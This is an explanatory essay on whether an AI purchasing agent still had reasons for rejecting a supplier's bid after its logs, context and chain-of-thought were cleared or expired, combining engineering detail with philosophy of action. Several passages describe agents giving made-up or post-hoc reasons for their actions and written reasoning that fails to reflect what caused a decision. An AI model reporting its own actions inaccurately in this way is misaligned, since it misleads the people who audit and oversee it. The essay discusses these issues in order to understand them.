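# Whether an AI agent has reasons for past actions that its records can no longer confirm

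## What does an AI agent's record contain, and where does it stop?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. The model writes a request to search a database or send an email, a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next output. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies, and eventually someone asks an agent why it did a particular thing. Right after the event, the answer can often draw on the text of the decision. Months later that text may not exist, because someone deleted it, a summary replaced it, or nobody stored it. A language model will produce a fluent answer in either case. How reliable the answer is depends partly on the engineering question of which records survive, and partly on older philosophical questions about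 what it is to act for a reason and how anyone comes to know their own reasons.

Beyond what training has built into it, a model can use only what is in its context window, the text it can read when it produces its next output. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, which is called chain of thought. An action log records what the agent did: its tool calls, their inputs and results, and their times. A decision log adds any reasoning or stated grounds the system recorded for each action. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision and plausible if it sounds convincing, and it can be either one without the other.

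### A rejected bid

In an invented example, a company's AI purchasing agent rejects supplier B's bid on 3 March. On 20 October, someone at the company asks the agent why. The company keeps its log for 180 days, so by then the log begins on 23 April, about seven weeks after the rejection. Outside the log, the rejection email and the bid survive, along with an undated line in the agent's memory file that reads "B rejected, delivery risk". The memory file is a text file where the agent leaves notes for its later sessions.

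The email records the outcome and the date. Any reason it gives is one suitable for telling a supplier, which may not be the reason for the decision. The bid shows what the agent could have read on 3 March. Its vague delivery clause would be there even if the agent had decided on price alone, so anyone rereading the bid in October could easily mistake the clause for the reason.

The line in the memory file looks most like a reason, but it is weaker evidence of one than it appears. It has no date, so it may come from the day of the rejection or from a tidying-up weeks later, and it could even concern an earlier bid from the same supplier. The comma is also ambiguous. The agent may have rejected B because of a delivery risk, or it may have rejected B and separately noted that B's deliveries are a risk.

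### What a single step leaves behind

On 3 March there was more to read. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the order of events in an agent's turn. The model writes reasoning and then a tool call, and the surrounding program returns the tool's result. The model may then reason about that result, call another tool, and so on until it writes its final text. In one turn, the purchasing agent might open the bid, query B's past deliveries and send the email. An action log records the calls, the results and the times, so it could show that the agent looked up the delivery history before it sent the email. That is valuable evidence, but a buyer who checked the delivery history and then rejected the bid on price would leave the same log.

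A decision log should fill this gap if there was reasoning to record, but sometimes there was none. In the adaptive mode that current Claude models use, Anthropic lets the model determine whether a request needs reasoning. The model may skip reasoning on a simple request, and the response then contains no reasoning block. Rejecting a plainly unsuitable bid could well be such a request. In that case, even a complete log would contain no reasoning for the rejection, because none was ever written.

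Several recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls on what they have just found and what they are about to do. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching the agent, distinct from reasoning. Under one display setting, however, they come back in the same form as summaries of reasoning, and a developer cannot tell the two apart. A stored line such as "B's delivery terms look weak, sending the rejection" might be either. The difference matters because a note to an observer serves a different purpose from the reasoning that precedes an action.

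### What drops out of the model's view

A context window has a fixed size, and long tasks fill it. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives 200,000 tokens as a common size and perhaps a million for the most advanced models, compared with roughly 10,000 for one academic paper. The crudest remedy is truncation, in which the software keeps a set number of the most recent exchanges and discards everything older, regardless of importance. In a purchasing session, the oldest material may well include the first bids and the user's instructions about how to weigh price against delivery.

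A more selective method clears particular kinds of content by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a scheme in which clearing begins by default once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The API, through which a customer's program calls the model, then replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. The older tool calls stay unless the developer chooses otherwise, so an agent can still read that it queried B's delivery history but not what the query returned. The customer's program still holds the full history, so a person could look up what the model no longer sees.

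Operators have good reasons to delete parts of an agent's context. Anthropic reports that in a 100-turn web-search evaluation, context editing cut token consumption by 84 per cent and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed because they ran out of context. Although the figure comes from the vendor's own test, the incentive to clear context is clear, and operators who do so are usually not thinking about whether the agent can later explain its actions.

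Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that work can continue. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends, Claude writes the summary on Anthropic's servers, and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. In Anthropic's example of a related version, which runs in the customer's own software, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. The default instruction for that summary includes "Decisions made and their rationale", so a reason for rejecting B has a fair chance of being kept, but as a restatement. The model writes it when the window is full, which may be long after the decision, and for a reader who has to continue the task. Developers may also use a cheaper model for the summary than for the original work. If the session runs on, a later compaction will summarise the summary. Anthropic lists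 tasks that require precise recall of early details among the less suitable uses.

OpenAI's compaction replaces the old text with an encrypted item that carries forward what OpenAI calls key prior state and reasoning. OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and tells developers who manage their own history that they can drop the items that came before it. If a company does this and keeps no other copy, its agent continues from some condensed version of its earlier reasons that no one at the company can read.

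An agent may also fail to notice that its context has been compacted. In a test of his own system, Waites set the threshold so low that a single message triggered compaction, and the summariser reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he asked the agent whether it had undergone compaction, it said it had not. It correctly described the summary in its window but said it was a briefing from the system. Once he added a line to the context with the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. This is an anecdote about one set-up, so it is not evidence of how often such mistakes occur. It does illustrate that text in a context window, including the line about supplier B, need not carry any sign of where it came from.

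A system can also discard an agent's reasoning while keeping the rest of the conversation. With o3 and o4-mini, the system discarded the reasoning after every turn and fed only inputs and outputs into the next, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. In its 2026 guide to reasoning models, OpenAI states that models released before GPT-5.6 drop reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer has the option to keep it and uses it, whereas GPT-5.6 models keep it by default. Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards keep the reasoning from all prior turns in context. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the current turn's reasoning.

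With a model of the older kind, then, the purchasing agent would have lost access to its reasoning long before October. If someone had asked "Why did you reject B?" in the very next message, on the afternoon of 3 March, the model would still have had the bid, its tool calls, the results and the email, but not the reasoning that led to the rejection.

Newer models keep more of their earlier reasoning, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI removes stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model or transfers the conversation to another organisation. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited the conversation that preceded it. On several of Anthropic's recent models, changing an earlier message invalidates the reasoning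 that follows, and the API then rejects the request or drops the reasoning. Anthropic says this is meant to prevent reasoning produced under one set of instructions from being replayed under another, possibly hostile, set. A company that uses its own code to shorten old transcripts and save money can, as a side effect, cut off the model's access to later reasoning.

An agent's work over several months is seldom one conversation. Each new session begins with an empty window, into which the software loads instructions and any memory file. The 20 October session shares no text with the 3 March session except what someone or something has carried over. Anthropic describes one way this can happen. When a conversation nears the point at which clearing starts, the system sends the model a warning, and the model can save what seems important to its memory files. The note "B rejected, delivery risk"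 may have been saved this way, just before the fuller text was cleared. Such notes can be wrong as well as short. The files belong to the customer, who, under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, controls how long they are kept.

### What people cannot read

In the cases so far, the model loses access to records that the operator often still has in full on disk. With the chain of thought, the operator is frequently the one without access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI provides the raw text. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and its recent models return an empty field by default. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form. The operator's program sends this encrypted block back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. OpenAI provides a summary only when a developer asks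 for one.

Asking the agent to write its reasoning into the visible answer does not get around this. Some current Claude models may refuse such a request, and Anthropic has a separate category for these refusals, "reasoning_extraction".

A decision log that the purchasing company assembled from either provider's output would therefore contain, at best, a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning. On the default settings, it would contain empty fields, encrypted text and any reasons the agent stated in its visible text. The company could store all of this for ten years and might still have nothing readable about why B lost. The log's expiry may therefore have removed less evidence of the agent's reasons than one would expect, but it did remove readable records of the tool calls, their results and their times.

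### What ends with time

Stored logs expire, and unlike the losses above, expiry removes a whole entry at once. The invented company's log entry for 3 March expires at the end of August. After that, the log no longer shows which files the agent opened before the rejection, or whether it looked at B's delivery history.

The providers' own copies are a poor fallback. According to its data controls documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. By default, it also keeps the stored state of its Responses API, the interface it recommends for reasoning models, for 30 days. Conversations and agents that customers store as such on its platform stay until the customer deletes them. Its compliance logs, a separate service for business customers, go back 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who want a longer record to download them continuously because it cannot recover deleted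 data. By default, Anthropic retains no prompts or outputs from its API, except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which it requires 30 days' retention. It generally keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them. It may keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and transcripts of local sessions covered by its Compliance API are kept for six years by default.

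These periods vary widely, so how long the provider's copy lasts depends on which product the company used. If the purchasing agent ran on a managed service and nobody deleted the transcript of 3 March, it might still be there in October. On an ordinary API with the 30-day period, the provider's copy would have been gone by early April, long before the company's own. Customers can also arrange for zero data retention, which means that, with some exceptions, the provider stores no content after it has returned the response. The key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier text that the model uses as it writes, is even shorter-lived, and OpenAI keeps its stored form for no more than 24 hours. For most agents, then, the record that matters is the one the operator keeps, for a period the operator sets within legal limits.

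Retiring a model deletes none of the text it produced, but it makes the model unavailable for replay, which means running the same model again on the original or a reconstructed context to see what it does. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, so a model could receive notice and retire within the 231 days between 3 March and 20 October. Claude Opus 3, for example, retired on 5 January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The loss may not be permanent, because Anthropic has undertaken to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but the purchasing company could not do so by itself.

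Changing models can also make saved reasoning unusable. Anthropic notes that a block of encrypted reasoning can be read only by the model that produced it and certain others. For Claude Fable 5.2, the only other one is Claude Mythos 5.2. If the company has since moved its agent to a model that can't read the saved block, the agent can't use it in October. The agent that answers the question may then be a different model from the one that rejected the bid, with the same job description and memory file, and it will very likely still use "I" when explaining the rejection.

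### Three questions about one answer

Suppose that on 20 October the agent answers, "I rejected B because of a delivery risk," but cannot back this up. It may still have had a reason for rejecting B, but a sensible answer doesn't establish that delivery risk was that reason. It helps to separate the reason the agent had from what it can know and what it may claim.

Whether the agent had a reason depends on what happened on 3 March. If the bid's lack of a delivery guarantee tipped the model towards rejection, the expiry of a log entry in August does not seem able to change that. One may doubt that anything in a language model amounts to acting for a reason, but that doubt would be just as strong if every log had survived.

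It is at least questionable whether the agent knows what its reason was, even if its answer is true. The session that answers in October has only a bid, an email and four words to work from. Delivery may really have decided the matter, but the agent would have given the same answer if those four words had been a careless note about something else. A fuller record would help only to the extent that it was accurate.

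An agent that says "I rejected B because of a delivery risk" may be claiming more than it is entitled to, even if the statement is true and the evidence for it is fairly good. It could instead say that its notes contain the line "B rejected, delivery risk" and that the log for that period no longer exists. The agent would then be claiming much less, and anyone at the company could check it. The agent may also need stronger evidence for the first statement when more is at stake, for instance when the question comes from a supplier about to contest the decision rather than from a curious colleague.

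## What makes it true that an agent acted for a reason?

Whether delivery risk was the agent's reason for rejecting supplier B depends on what makes a consideration someone's reason. Philosophers distinguish two uses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also be her motivating reason. But if she is corrupt, she may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, and as a minister she has no normative reason to help his company.

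B's vague delivery clause was a normative reason for the rejection on 3 March, and it still is in October. But the agent's motivating reason may have been something else, even something false. If the agent misread a price in euros as pounds, it may have rejected B for being over budget when B was within budget. Some facts, such as a software fault that cut the last page off the bid, explain an action without being anyone's reason for it.

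### Reasons as causes

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, he was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, and another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the view that reasons are causes is still dominant. The paper opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

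Davidson analysed a person's reason for an action as a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants, duties, tastes and policies. In the purchasing case, the attitude might be a preference for suppliers who deliver on time, and the belief might be that turning B down will spare the company late deliveries. The attitude and belief explain the action only under some descriptions. Suppose the email rejecting B also left the company with only one valve supplier, and the agent did not know this. Delivery risk may then be the reason the agent rejected B but not the reason it left the company with one valve supplier, although it did both by sending the same email.

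Davidson's central point is that someone can have an attitude and a belief that give them a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. Suppose B's bid was both vague about delivery and slightly over the price limit, and the agent had registered both facts. Either fact would make sense of the rejection. In Davidson's view, the reason the agent acted on is the one that caused the rejection.

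Davidson agreed with his opponents that a reason explains an action by showing what the person saw in it, or by placing it in a familiar pattern of rules and purposes, but he rejected their view that this is enough without causes. A driver who nears a turn, knows he should signal and then raises his arm had a reason to raise it, but these facts do not show that he raised it for that reason. The rejection of B likewise fits both a pattern of caution about delivery and a pattern of care about money, so the fit alone does not favour either explanation.

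If reasons are causes, the expiry of the log removes evidence of the agent's reason but doesn't change the reason itself. People often know that something had a cause without knowing what it was. Davidson observes that when a bridge collapses from a structural defect, we may not know what events led to the collapse, but we can still be sure that there were some. We also don't need to know a law connecting delivery clauses with rejections to know that a clause caused a rejection. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if they can't predict which blows will break which windows.

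Davidson also thought that people could be wrong about their own reasons. In his example, a man has two motives for poisoning Charles, to save him from pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which one made him do it. So an agent could have misreported its reason on the afternoon of 3 March, even with every record intact. It could also have oversimplified its reason. Davidson notes that what afterwards looks like the reason was often one consideration among many when the person acted. The note "B rejected, delivery risk" may be accurate but leave out the role of price.

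As he acknowledged, his account has a gap, because a suitable attitude and belief can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose the agent's concern about delivery led it to write such a long analysis that the software cleared B's bid from the context window, and the agent then rejected B for having submitted no bid. Concern about delivery caused the rejection, but the agent did not reject B for that reason. Philosophers therefore add that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but they have not agreed on what the right way is. According to *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, someone acts for a reason when she represents a consideration as a normative reason for the action and this representation explains the action in the right way. This account is more demanding, but it still relies on the phrase "in the right way". Even a log that proved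 that delivery affected the outcome would therefore not be enough to prove that delivery was the agent's reason.

### Anscombe's "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed defining intentional actions by a question rather than by their causes. They are the actions to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I wasn't aware I was doing that" denies that the question applies. The reply "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, just as "none" accepts the question of how much money someone has in his pocket.

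Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves. She compared this knowledge to a shopper's list, which she contrasted with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in his record, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he bought.

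In October, the purchasing agent can produce only the detective's kind of list, because it has to work out what probably happened from the surviving documents, as a stranger would. It therefore lacks the special knowledge that Anscombe described, but this does not show that the rejection was unintentional. Whether Anscombe's "Why?" applies to an action depends on how things stood when someone performed it. A buyer who turned down a bid in 1998 may now honestly reply "I have no idea", and nobody would infer that he turned it down by accident.

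Her account does cast doubt on whether the agent had this knowledge in March. If the model could report its reason on 3 March only by rereading its own text, it was in the detective's position from the start. Whether models have any better access to their own processing is an empirical question, and a log would not give them that access if they lacked it.

### Reasons as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett offered a less demanding standard based on the intentional stance, which we take towards a system when we predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) adopts this stance for AI systems because it lets people describe them in familiar terms without making large claims about what goes on inside them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a related view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs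 and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

An interpreter would want to see more than one rejection. Suppose the agent handled sixty bids that spring, and regularly turned down cheap ones with vague delivery terms and accepted more expensive ones with firm dates. We would expect this record if the agent cared about delivery, but not if it cared only about price. By October, many of the sixty bids are missing from the log, so the interpreter has much less evidence. But the missing records don't change how the agent behaved. Dennett held in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more compactly than by listing it in full, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

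An interpretationist should sometimes say that the agent had no definite reason. If B's bid was both too expensive and too vague about delivery, concern about price and concern about delivery both predict that the agent would reject it. The rest of the agent's behaviour, including what it would have done with slightly different bids, may favour one interpretation. If it does not, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. An intact log would not have helped, because the indefiniteness would lie in the agent's behaviour, not in what people know about it. Davidson, by contrast, could still say that one of the two concerns caused the rejection.

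### Being able to answer

Some philosophers tie reasons more closely to justification. T. M. Scanlon holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that others can properly ask a person to defend actions and attitudes that depend on that person's judgement. Pamela Hieronymi's *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer made it hard to see what part a person's own reasons play in explaining an action. On her alternative, roughly, a person acts for a reason when they take certain considerations to settle whether to do something, thereby intend to do it, and carry out that intention. Because the person has settled a question, others may ask what settled it. On this account, delivery risk was the agent's reason if the agent took it to settle whether to reject B.

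Whether an agent that can no longer give its reason for a past action still had one depends on when it has to be able to give it. If the ability must last, reasons for past actions can come and go, which is very strange. A human buyer who rejected B over delivery and lost his memory in July would, from then on, have rejected B for no reason. If he found his notebook in November and remembered, he would have rejected B over delivery after all. It is much more natural to say that he had the reason throughout but could not always give it.

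The requirement that an agent be able to give its reason is more plausible if it applies at the time of the action. If someone could say nothing in favour of what he was doing, even while doing it, it is doubtful that he acted for a reason. An agent whose model loses its reasoning after every turn can give its reason only briefly, but that is enough. If it could have given its reason just before it sent the email, it met the requirement, regardless of what happened to the text that evening.

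Being answerable can also mean that others are entitled to an answer, whether or not one is available. In that sense the agent, or the company behind it, may still owe B an explanation in October, and being unable to give one could be a failing. Similarly, a firm that has lost its receipts still spent the money on something, and may still have to account for it.

The philosopher Robert Brandom takes a more social view, explaining meaning through what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises the idea: commitments and entitlements exist only within practices in which participants assess one another and keep score. If so, the agent may by October have lost its entitlement to assert that delivery was the reason, because it can no longer support the assertion. That would not show that it lacked the reason on 3 March. But if no one was in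 a position to hold the agent to anything that day, there was no such practice for it to take part in, and the problem dates from March rather than from the expiry of the log.

### Forgotten grounds

Philosophers of knowledge have debated extensively what remains when someone forgets the grounds of a belief. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), pointed out that people rarely keep track of why they believe things. If they had to drop every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would lose much of what they know. He thought it sensible to avoid cluttering the mind with old justifications, and to give up a belief only when one comes to think its grounds were bad. Operators act on a similar principle when they clear an agent's context, though mainly to reduce token costs.

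Alvin Goldman's "Internalism Exposed" (1999) contains a case that closely resembles the memory file. Sally read in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, but that it would not be if she had read it in an unreliable tabloid and forgotten that, even though her present state of mind might be exactly the same. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman replied, in "Internalism Defended" (2001), that anything that justifies Sally's belief now can be found in her present state, such as how clearly she seems to remember the fact, or what she knows about how reliable her memory generally is.

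Like Sally's belief, the agent's note can have a good or a bad source. Goldman's view would suggest that the agent may reasonably go on believing that B is a delivery risk if the words "delivery risk" came from a careful reading of B's bid, but not if they came from a mix-up with another supplier. The memory file would look the same in both cases. Conee and Feldman would ask what the agent can tell in October about how reliable its notes usually are. The comparison is not exact, since Sally retained her belief and the agent in the October session is reading the note for the first time. The agent is perhaps more like someone who has found an old diary and believes it is hers.

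However that dispute ends, it supports at most the agent's claim that B is a delivery risk, not its claim that this is why it rejected B. Similarly, Sally is entitled to say that broccoli is healthy, but not that she believes it because of the *New York Times*, since she has forgotten that source. If the delivery clause is still vague in October, the agent may even have an excellent reason to reject a new bid from B, and anyone can check that reason. The same reason was available on 3 March, but the agent can no longer look up whether it acted on it then.

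### If nobody can check

If no one can ever find out whether the agent acted on delivery or on price, a sceptic may ask what difference there is between the two claims. Verificationists held that a statement about the world has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. If they were right, an agent could not have an uncheckable reason, and the dispute about B would be empty.

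Verificationists usually required only that a claim be checkable in principle, not that someone could check it today. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer counted "there are mountains on the far side of the Moon" as meaningful, although no rocket could then take anyone there, because we know what observation would decide it. We also know roughly what would have decided the case of B. On 3 March someone could have given the same model the same bid with a guaranteed delivery date and seen whether it still rejected the bid. With the right tools, someone might also have traced which parts of the bid affected the output. Nobody did either, but that does not make the question meaningless.

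A more radical position, which Michael Dummett explored in "The Reality of the Past" (1969), is that a statement about the past can be true only if evidence for it is available or could become available. This does cast doubt on whether the agent had a reason for rejecting B. But it also means that people can change what is true about the past by destroying records. Suppose the agent rejected B because a manager had told it to favour his cousin's firm. If the manager then deleted every trace of the instruction, it would no longer be true that favouritism had decided the contract. Few people would accept that. We ordinarily think that destroying evidence hides what happened, and we object to it for that reason.

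The verificationist does have a point about cases where the record is complete. If researchers had every number the model computed on 3 March and every output it would have produced for every variation of the bid, and still could not tell whether delivery or price was the reason, they would begin to suspect that the question had no answer, perhaps because both had contributed and neither deserved to be called the reason. A missing record cannot justify that suspicion, which depends on having all the evidence and still finding no answer.

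### Can a language model have motivating reasons?

All this assumes that the agent was capable of acting for a reason. Sceptics say that AI systems act merely in accordance with reasons, as a calculator's output accords with the rules of arithmetic. Keshet (2026) sets out the sceptical case in full in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, where his subject is moral responsibility. He thinks responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments, and that such an agent must have states that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading seems to be about the temperature, but only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like thermometers in these respects.

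Keshet bases his argument on how the models work. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, often with an element of chance. Keshet argues that chance makes the output vary without making the choice the model's own. He says the same of models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model may generate several explanations and keep the most frequent one, but doing so does not amount to understanding them as competing reasons or endorsing one as its own. On this view, if the purchasing agent wrote "price acceptable, delivery weak" before it rejected B, it would have produced the kind of text that deliberation produces, without deliberating.

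Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes the opposite side. She is a functionalist, so she holds that something counts as a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. She argues that critics who dismiss models as text predictors confuse the goal of training with the mechanism that training produced to reach it. She borrows a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. She thinks current models arguably show some of this responsiveness, since they set themselves subgoals and balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in cases that no fixed rule covers. By this standard, it matters whether the agent would have accepted B's bid if the delivery date had been firm.

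Keshet replies that models do not meet this standard, since they follow statistical correlations and do not recognise reasons as reasons. But "statistical" only describes how a model learned and how it computes. One could likewise describe a human buyer's brain in terms of firing rates without showing that she ignores reasons. Sekatskaya's standard is, however, easy to meet if one overlooks the word "recognise". A spam filter would have let a message through if one suspicious phrase had been missing, and nobody thinks that it weighed the phrase. Her examples show that models adjust flexibly to circumstances, which is more than a spam filter does, but whether this amounts to recognising reasons is disputed. She also relies on what Claude 3 Opus wrote in its private reasoning during an experiment, and experiments have cast doubt on how far such writing reflects what causes a model's behaviour.

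Evidence from inside a model is more direct. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the new line, influenced the words that followed, and led to a line ending in "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the pattern fulfils essential functions of an intention. A follower of Davidson would look for this sort of internal state, one whose content fits the action and which helps to cause it. However, the evidence concerns only one rhyme, and choosing a last word is very different from weighing delivery against price.

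Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, base a definition of AI agency on Davidson. An action must rest on beliefs and desires and follow rationally from them, and an observer must be able to trace it causally to them. They favour systems that store beliefs and preferences as separate quantities that anyone can inspect, and they contrast these with deep networks trained end to end. A language model is such a network, so it might satisfy Davidson's condition without anyone being able to identify its reason by inspecting it. The definition should require only that an observer could have traced the action at the time. Otherwise the purchasing agent would have stopped counting as an agent in this transaction when its log entry expired at the end of August.

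Ward surveys much of the evidence on whether language models have the properties of persons, including agency, and finds it "surprisingly inconclusive". He notes that several theories of mind would ascribe beliefs and intentions to some AI systems because of how they tend to behave or what they represent internally. But he adds that language models can change their behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt. If the agent would have accepted B's bid had it come first in the folder instead of last, delivery risk is at best part of the reason it rejected the bid.

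It seems reasonable to grant that the agent may have had a motivating reason in a thin sense, in that it represented B's delivery terms and this led it to reject the bid in roughly the way a concern about delivery should. Keshet could still be right about moral responsibility. On most views, a dog that scratches at the door because it wants to go out acts for a reason, but nobody holds it morally responsible. It remains open, with or without the log, whether the agent also treated the delivery terms as a reason in the fuller sense that Keshet requires.

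### Whose reason was it?

If there was a reason on 3 March, whatever had it may not be what says "I" in October. Philosophers disagree about what "I" refers to when a language model uses it, and Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates. One is the model itself, the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. But the same model may have been writing poems for other customers while it rejected B, so it is odd to attribute a concern about deliveries to it. Another candidate is the hardware, but successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

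A third candidate is what they call the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory thread of a conversation. The thread can continue even if the company switches to another model halfway through. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts even that long, because he thinks little beyond the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries a great deal of internal information from step to step, including states like the plan to write "rabbit". They add their own candidate, the persona, a stable character with recognisable values that a model can take on in many conversations.

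These views have different implications for B. If the owner of the reason was a virtual instance, it ended with the conversation of 3 March. A thread might in principle last longer, but it continues by passing on the conversation, and a four-word entry in a memory file passes on very little of it. If the owner was the model, it is still there in October unless the company has upgraded. If the owner was a persona, a careful buyer who dislikes vague clauses, it may have reappeared in October, possibly even in a new model that adopts the same character.

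Losing the record removes evidence and also the October agent's best claim to be the agent that was moved in March. It does not change what moved that agent. When a conversation moves to a new server, the model usually processes the whole transcript again. Beckmann and Butlin explain that if the model is the same, this recreates very nearly the same internal states. A different model builds its own states, with partly different content, and might end the rhyming line with "habit". So if the company had kept the full text of 3 March, including the reasoning in a form the model could use, the same model could have returned in October to roughly the state in which it rejected B. Without that text, no one can resume the conversation.

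Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, regard this kind of discontinuity as typical of language-model agents. They argue that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises and reinserts earlier text. Whoever tidied the purchasing agent's memory file therefore helped to decide what the agent, in later sessions, could believe it had done. Sekatskaya, who is much more willing to call these systems agents, also thinks that fully developed digital agents would need a memory that carries their beliefs and intentions across sessions.

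Perrier and Bennett also observe that corporations, which have no bodies, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. A company can treat "the purchasing agent" the same way, as a post that different sessions and models hold in turn. A new purchasing manager who has read her predecessor's file may say "we turned B down over delivery", and no one thinks she is remembering the decision or describing her own reasoning. When the agent says in October that it rejected B, its "I" makes most sense if we read it the way we read the manager's "we".

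## What does a complete record show about why an agent acted?

Suppose the purchasing company had kept its logs for a year. On 20 October someone opens the entry for 3 March and finds every tool call, result and time. Suppose also that the agent ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the company could store the reasoning word for word instead of a summary or an encrypted block. Even this complete record may not show why the agent rejected supplier B.

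### What the actions prove

In the invented entry, the agent opened B's bid at 9.02. At 9.04 it queried B's delivery history, which showed four late deliveries out of twenty. It looked up the price limit at 9.05 and sent the rejection at 9.07. The surrounding program wrote these lines as it carried out the calls, so they do not depend on the model's account of itself. They show what the agent did, in what order, and what it could have known when it acted.

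That is enough to rule out some reasons. If B's drivers went on strike on 5 March, the strike was not the agent's reason. If the agent claims in October that C's warranty was better, but C's warranty appears nowhere in the model's input, the claim is almost certainly made up.

Auditors can also use such a log to check whether evidence supported an action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a charge on a customer's account. The refund requires evidence that the charge is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. The agent may have permission to make the refund, and the refund may go through, even if nothing the agent looked up beforehand supports it. Evidence about a different charge does not support the refund, even if the amounts match. By the same standard, the four late deliveries support the rejection only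 if B made them, rather than a supplier with a similar name.

An agent can have good grounds for an action and still act on different ones. For example, a buyer may find grounds for rejecting a bid in the supplier's delivery record but reject it because of the price. *From Evidence to Action* states that neither the information available to a model nor the record of what it did establishes what the model internally relied on.

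Logs are better at locating mistakes. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check agents' logs against a list of requirements, such as using tools correctly, without telling the model whether the agent had completed its task. Agents had lost track of the task's state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. A similar check might show that the purchasing agent copied B's delivery date wrongly at 9.02 and never corrected it. The company would then know where the error occurred, but not whether the agent rejected B because of it.

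### What written reasoning adds

Suppose the stored reasoning reads: "Price within limit. No guaranteed delivery date, and four of twenty orders late. Reject." Unlike the action log, this singles out delivery from everything else the agent had read. It may still not explain the decision, though many researchers assume that such reasoning does. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

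But a model can produce those sentences in several ways. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, note that written reasoning may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it. The purchasing agent could have reached its decision while writing, or it could have decided to reject the bid while reading it and then written reasoning that fitted that decision. In the second case, the text would be a post-hoc rationalisation even though it came before the email. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

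If Davidson is right that a motivating reason must help to cause the action, someone has to change something and see whether the action changes too, because reading the text more closely will not settle what caused it. Researchers have planted an influence on a decision and looked for it in the text, to test whether the reasoning leaves out things that influenced the decision. They have also altered the text to see whether the decision depends on it at all.

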